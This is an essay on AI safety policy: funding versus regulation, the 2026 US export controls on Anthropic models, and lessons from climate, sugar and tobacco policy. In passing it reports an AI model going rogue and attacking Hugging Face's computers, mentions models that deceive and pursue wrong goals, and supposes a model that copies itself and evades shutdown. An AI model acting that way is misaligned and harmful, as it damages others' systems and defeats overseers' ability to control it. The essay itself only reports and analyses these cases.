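Contrary to the usual argument, restriction was also easier than funding in this episode. The administration could restrict two models in a day under an export law that Congress had passed years earlier, but it couldn't give CAISI another $10 million without Congress. The June order also relied on existing appropriations, and the Treasury hadn't asked for money for the cybersecurity clearinghouse it was supposed to set up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House budget office had to look for grant programmes with relevant money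 to spare.

Restrictions like this are easy to impose but also easy to drop or misuse. A blog essay for the Harvard Law Review questioned whether the directive could apply the export rules to the models themselves. The government finished its voluntary framework in August but still hadn't published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that even which models the framework covered was unclear. According to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, one official has said the government will probably use export controls again on companies that don't "cooperate".

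The government can even penalize a company for being cautious. In February, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued, and the courts have blocked one designation and upheld another, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The export controls were more clearly linked to safety, since Mythos was unusually good at hacking. But they limited who could use a finished model, and Chatham House notes that restrictions just before release don't slow the development of the next one.

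### What the cases can and can't settle

The table puts funding first, followed by rules and restrictions.

| Measure | How far it got | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US safety tax credit | Advocates proposed it for the 2025 budget law | Not enacted |
| H.R. 9363, CAISI funding | Unanimous committee vote | Not law |
| UK AI Security Institute | Funded since 2023 | Budget rising |
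| SB 1047 (California) | Passed by the legislature | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Law | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law | Starts January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Law | Partly in force |
| EU AI liability directive | Proposed | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals | Draft or introduced | Not law |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Imposed by the executive | Lifted after 18 days |

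The number of successes in this table is not a reliable guide to how easily subsidies and penalties pass, because the table contains well-known cases, which tend to be controversial. Small research grants inside large budget bills pass without anyone writing about them, so the table probably understates how often funding succeeds. Politicians also introduce some strict bills to make a point, without expecting them to pass, which makes rules look harder to enact than they are.

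A fairer test would start with every AI safety proposal that a set of legislatures considered over several years. Researchers would classify each proposal as a subsidy or a penalty and record how much it would cost before checking whether it passed. They could then compare proposals with similar costs. A $20 million grant programme and a licensing system differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals very little about subsidies and penalties in general.

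The easiest policy to pass may not be the best one to attempt. Suppose a $20 million programme has an 80% chance of passing and a $100 million programme has a 30% chance. The expected funding is $16 million for the smaller programme and $30 million for the larger, so the larger one is better to attempt if each dollar does as much good. Like the smaller programme, a disclosure law that companies already comply with passes easily and changes little.

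### Do incidents change the order?

Fox expected his argument to hold only temporarily. He predicted that a "wake-up moment" would probably come within one to three years and bring calls for stricter rules. It might be a serious accident, a wave of job losses or something unforeseen. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, also expected political interest to rise and fall, and advised campaigners to draft regulations before the next rise.

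The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. Mythos's hacking abilities led to the June order and the export controls. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. By December, members of Congress had written bills that would have seemed hopeless when Fox was writing. As recently as August 2025, Kraus had described governments as retreating from AI safety.

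But the July attack helped the case for funding as well as rules. At a hearing that week, Obernolte used it to argue for more CAISI funding. The FRONTIER Act appeared the same month, but the attack can't have inspired all of it, because much of it came from the draft that he and Trahan had released in June. An incident seems to make both kinds of policy more popular. It favours restrictions in the short run because a government can issue an order within days but usually can't provide new money until the next budget.

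The incident doesn't have to involve dangerous AI. In November, a scandal over Nvidia and a customer accused of helping China get restricted chips increased support for tighter export controls. House leaders of both parties backed adding them to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. One proposal under discussion, a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, would restrict capability development there more than any safety grant would.

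Fox also warned that companies would use quiet periods to make themselves hard to regulate later, by becoming important to the economy and the armed forces. There was a hint of this in June, when, according to Lawfare, the government wanted to settle its dispute with Anthropic quickly, partly because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the American AI industry. If AI companies become more important to the stock market, even a serious accident may lead only to brief restrictions.

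### The comparison with climate policy

Climate policy has tested subsidies and penalties for much longer. *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), by the political scientist Jonas Meckling and colleagues, argued that governments should subsidise clean energy before they put a price on carbon. A carbon price imposes immediate costs on coal, oil and heavy industry, which are already organised to fight it. Subsidies create wind and solar companies, with workers and investors who want the industry to grow. Those companies can later support a carbon price, because it makes their competitors' energy more expensive. The paper found that places with carbon pricing had usually supported renewable energy first.

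Penalties have been politically vulnerable. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014. Voters in Washington state rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. British Columbia's tax lasted from 2008 until 2025, when the province abolished it for consumers. But Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, and Washington's legislature passed a system of tradable pollution permits in 2021, which voters chose to keep in 2024.

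The most expensive American subsidies were also vulnerable. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created or extended clean energy tax credits that Congress's analysts expected to cost about $270 billion over ten years. No Republican voted for it, and the vice president broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. The 2025 budget law that left out the AI safety credit also needed a tie-breaking vote. It cut back many of the clean energy credits, ending those for electric cars within months and setting early deadlines for wind and solar projects.

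The credits had gained defenders by then, which is consistent with Meckling's argument. In 2024, 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal all of them, because companies were already investing in their districts. Some credits survived, including support for nuclear power. The 2022 law also charged oil and gas companies for leaking methane, and Congress postponed that charge until 2034. Congress therefore weakened both the subsidies and the penalty after the other party took control.

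Clean energy subsidies differ most from AI safety subsidies in who receives them. Solar companies compete with coal companies, so they gain when the government taxes coal. An AI developer that receives a safety credit would itself pay the penalty, so the credit wouldn't give it a reason to support one. Academics with alignment grants might support strict rules, but they can't offer senators new factories in their states, as solar companies can.

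Auditors are the closest equivalent to the solar industry. If governments pay for testing tools and train people to use them, companies that sell audits could grow large enough to lobby for mandatory audits. But AI developers would still be their customers, so the auditors might prefer frequent audits to strict ones.

Clean energy also became much cheaper as companies produced more of it, which made carbon pricing less painful. Safety research may not get cheaper in the same way, because each new generation of models can bring problems that the old methods don't solve. Germany and other countries had decades to build up their solar and wind industries, whereas Fox was trying to use a period of one to three years.

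In one respect, AI penalties should be easier to pass than carbon taxes. Drivers notice a carbon tax whenever they buy petrol, but fines on frontier developers fall first on a handful of companies, and most voters would never see them on a bill.

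## Does paying for safety work prepare the way for regulation or replace it?

In Meckling's account of climate policy, subsidies helped carbon pricing by creating companies that wanted it. Safety funding could help AI regulation more directly, because it pays for the tests and trains the people that a regulator needs. But a government that funds research can also claim to have dealt with the problem and do nothing else.

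### What a regulator needs first

A law against releasing dangerous models is useless if nobody can tell which models are dangerous. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts once the danger is obvious will be too late.

They also want an agency, not the legislature, to decide which models a law covers. California's SB 1047 set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the world's best reasoning models, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, California would have needed another law to change the threshold. An agency could have updated it much faster.

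A well-funded regulator can also work more quickly. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the example of American drug approvals. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration start charging companies for reviews. After this and later reforms, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9.

Regulation can also help safety research. Carvão (2024), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that companies need rules to motivate them to do this research. A developer that must pass a test before selling its model will fund research on how to pass it.

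### How research can change what the law expects

In negligence cases, courts often judge reasonable care by what others in the industry do, but they can require more. In 1928, two American tugboats lost two barges of coal in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owner liable in 1932, partly because radios were cheap. If a public institute published a cheap and effective test for AI models, a court might decide that a careful developer would have used it.

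Fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from doing safety research themselves. *Tobacco Company Efforts* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) explains that cigarette companies had been trying to make a safer cigarette since at least the 1950s. They lost interest in the 1980s, partly because the technology had failed and partly because their lawyers feared that a safer cigarette would expose their other brands to lawsuits. A government has no brands to protect, so it can fund research that a company's lawyers would rather avoid.

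In genetic engineering, a funding condition became law in one city but may have replaced regulation at the national level. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Abiri notes that these became the basis of official US guidelines in July 1976. The National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of its grants, so laboratories with only private money could ignore them. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for every laboratory in the city. Congress considered national rules but never passed any, perhaps because the guidelines seemed to be enough.

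AI has only partial examples of publicly funded safety work becoming a legal requirement. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives some companies a defence if they substantially follow a risk framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. The law rewards companies for using a publicly funded method but doesn't require them to use it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act turned the voluntary practice of writing safety plans into a legal duty, but developers had paid for that work themselves.

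### The sugar industry and tooth decay

In the late 1960s, the US National Institute of Dental Research planned a programme to wipe out tooth decay within ten years. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) uses the sugar industry's internal documents to show that the industry had known since at least 1950 that sugar damaged teeth. It therefore looked for ways to prevent decay without people eating less sugar. With chocolate and sweet manufacturers, it funded work on a vaccine and on an enzyme to break up plaque.

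Eight of the nine members of the committee that set the public programme's priorities also joined the sugar industry's expert panel. The ninth member's research had identified table sugar as the worst cause of decay on smooth tooth surfaces. Kearns and colleagues found that 78% of the industry's written submission reappeared, copied or paraphrased, in the institute's 1971 call for research. The call did not include developing a standard test of which foods cause decay, although nobody at the institute's workshop had argued against developing one.

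Regulators later needed that test. In 1978, the Federal Trade Commission proposed limits on advertising decay-causing foods to children, and in 1980 the health department proposed keeping such foods out of schools. Both plans failed, in large part because of lobbying and the lack of a standard way to identify the foods. Experts agreed on a test in 1985, but only for showing that a product was safe for teeth.

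The documents don't prove that the industry changed the institute's mind. The institute's scientific director had said in September 1969, before the industry sent its submission, that cutting sugar was impractical. The programme's fluoride treatments and dental sealants worked, but the vaccine and the enzyme did not, and 64% of children still had tooth decay in 1980.

This case supports both sides. Research on making sugar less harmful replaced research that could have justified limiting it, but the limits failed partly because nobody had funded the right test. An AI programme could make the same mistake if it funded ways to make models safer but not research into which models are too dangerous to release.

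### Delay and dependence

Companies can also delay regulation by calling for more research. When the Scottish government consulted on rules for e-cigarettes, businesses regularly asked it to commission more studies first, according to *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government’s consultation*. More evidence might have improved the rules, but waiting for it would have let the businesses keep selling as before. AI developers could use a similar delay to become harder to regulate, as Fox feared.

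Researchers who rely on an industry for money may reach conclusions that suit it. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Of the studies whose authors had no financial conflict of interest, 95.1% found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those funded by the tobacco industry. The industry may have chosen scientists who already agreed with it, so the gap doesn't show that money changed anyone's conclusions. A regulator who read only the industry's studies would still have seen little reason to act. Public money reduces this danger, but the Alignment Project takes money from the companies whose systems its grantees study.

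The evidence from AI so far is mixed. Britain has the best-funded testing institute and still has no law for frontier developers, which makes the funding look like a substitute for regulation. But ministers also had to worry about American retaliation, and they might have delayed the law even if the institute had not existed. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would give new powers to CAISI, an existing testing centre. There, funding looks more like preparation for regulation. California passed SB 53 without first funding a large testing body, so a government can regulate without one if the rules mostly require disclosure.

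### Researchers and time

Funding and regulation also affect how much safety research people can finish before dangerous systems arrive, because funding pays for more researchers and rules that slow capability development give them more time. A 2024 forum post, *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, tries to compare the two. It replies to a critic who thought campaigners should concentrate on stopping dangerous AI rather than asking for research money.

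The post assumes that twice as much time produces twice as much progress. Twice as many researchers produce less than that, because some work takes time however many people do it. The post's figures imply that progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers:

progress = P × T × √N

T is the number of years, N is the number of researchers, and P is how productive the work is. If P is 1, 100 researchers working for five years make 5 × 10 = 50 units of progress. The table shows what happens if the money or the time doubles.

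| | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers | 50 | 100 |
| 200 researchers | 71 | 141 |

Doubling the number of researchers adds 21 units of progress if they have five years and 41 if they have ten. The effects of funding and delay multiply, so each adds more progress when a government provides both. But if a government doubled funding and then dropped a rule that would have doubled the time, researchers would make 71 units of progress, compared with 100 under the rule without the extra funding.

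The post also assumes that a delay would give more people time to train. If doubling the time also doubled the number of researchers, progress would be 2 × √2 = 2.83 times as great. Without a delay, a government would need to fund eight times as many researchers to match this. The post estimates that alignment spending is up to $0.2 billion a year, so this would cost up to $1.6 billion a year.

The post guesses that a ten-year delay would cost AI companies $5 trillion. The extra research money would total $14 billion over the same period, less than 0.3% as much. The post therefore treats a delay as more powerful but money as much easier to get, and recommends asking for both.

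The result depends heavily on the square root, which is a rough guess. The next table shows the result for alternatives to the square root, with the post's other assumptions unchanged.

| If progress rises with | Doubling researchers multiplies progress by | Doubling time and researchers multiplies it by | Researchers needed to match the delay | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of researchers | 2 | 4 | 4 times as many | $0.8 billion |
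| Its square root | 1.41 | 2.83 | 8 times as many | $1.6 billion |
| Its fourth root | 1.19 | 2.38 | 32 times as many | $6.4 billion |

These costs are probably too low, because hiring so many people quickly would push up salaries.

Extra time may also be worth less than the post's main estimate. Researchers learn by studying advanced models, and during a pause they would have weaker ones to study. If the extra five years were half as productive, the delay would multiply progress by 2.12, and 4.5 times as many researchers could achieve the same gain without it.

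Funding can reduce the time available for safety work if it pays for research that also improves capabilities. If doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.41 times as fast, having 30% less time would roughly cancel the gain, because 1.41 × 0.7 is about one.

### Prepare now, regulate later

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare for regulation without restricting developers yet. They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, and that its military uses will eventually force governments to oversee it. They therefore want governments to spend almost without limit on testing, expert staff and security. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, describes this as buying in advance the tools a government might need in a crisis.

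Their plan does include some duties for companies, such as reporting the results of safety tests. They think these duties would cost very little. A rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. Bullock (2026) adds that the approach can work alongside liability and private regulators.

One objection is that officials with new powers will want to use them. Winter and Bullock accept this risk and rely on elected politicians to supervise the officials. They also leave broad emergency powers out of their plan, and cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as an example of how a government can abuse such powers.

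A harder problem is deciding when to stop preparing and start regulating. Winter and Bullock say stronger rules could become necessary when transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but companies and officials may disagree about when that has happened. One of their suggestions, passing rules that take effect automatically if a specified event occurs, would help because a government could otherwise go on preparing indefinitely. For example, a legislature could require licences once a public institute found that a model could copy itself and evade shutdown.

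### Regulate now

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks governments are already putting off regulation for a bad reason, which is the belief that they must give up safety rules to win a race. This belief depends on three assumptions:

- a country that gets ahead will stay ahead
- safety rules slow developers down enough to matter
- being first makes a country safer, even if its systems have few safeguards

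Abiri disputes the first by citing a public ranking in which users compare chatbots. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. In late 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind, but that lead is too small to let a country win first and deal with safety later.

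Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is weaker. Britain's financial regulator lets some companies test new products under supervision, and it authorised them 40% faster than usual. But it may have picked companies that were easier to approve. Abiri also mentions a Chinese security review that held up Baidu's chatbot for about six months. A delay that long could eliminate a lead of only a few months.

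Abiri replies that such a short lead isn't worth the danger, because rivals will soon have the same capabilities and everyone will have fewer safeguards. This argument is most convincing for harms that cross borders, such as engineered diseases, and less convincing if a few months' lead would give a country a decisive military advantage.

Abiri also disputes that safety researchers need ever more advanced models to study. Researchers already have models that deceive people and pursue the wrong goals, and they still don't understand why. If Abiri is right, researchers would lose less productivity during a pause than in the earlier example.

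### Fund safety and leave capability largely free

In *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in Law & Liberty, McGinnis again called for grants instead of restrictions, and added green cards for foreign computer scientists. He argues that less free countries are more likely to build malevolent AI, so the United States should try to develop advanced AI before they do. Third Way's *An AI Agenda for a New Era* is more moderate. It calls slowing AI through regulation "a fool's errand" because China would take the lead, but it also says having no rules would be dangerous.

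Funding safety research instead of regulating AI works only if the research keeps up with capabilities and developers use the results without being legally required to. They did use human feedback to train models, which made their products better. They have much less reason to adopt a method that makes a model slower or more expensive. Even if most adopted it, one developer that refused could still cause a disaster.

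### What each position predicts

| Position | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now, regulate later | Governments with well-funded testing bodies respond to dangers with narrower rules that last longer | A well-prepared government ignores a clear danger, or reporting duties noticeably delay new models |
| Regulate now | Leads stay short, and countries with safety rules keep up with those without them | One country stays years ahead, or developers leave regulated markets |
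| Fund safety and leave capability largely free | Developers adopt publicly funded safety methods voluntarily, even when these reduce profits | Effective methods exist, but developers don't use them |

The American export controls of June 2026 fit the first prediction. Two months earlier, Winter and Bullock had warned that an unprepared government might regulate harshly or incompetently. The United States, which had spent little on its testing centre, then imposed sweeping controls on two models and lifted them within three weeks. But no better-prepared government faced the same decision, so it is unclear whether more funding would have led to a better one. Britain has experts who can test such models, but no AI law that would let them block a release.
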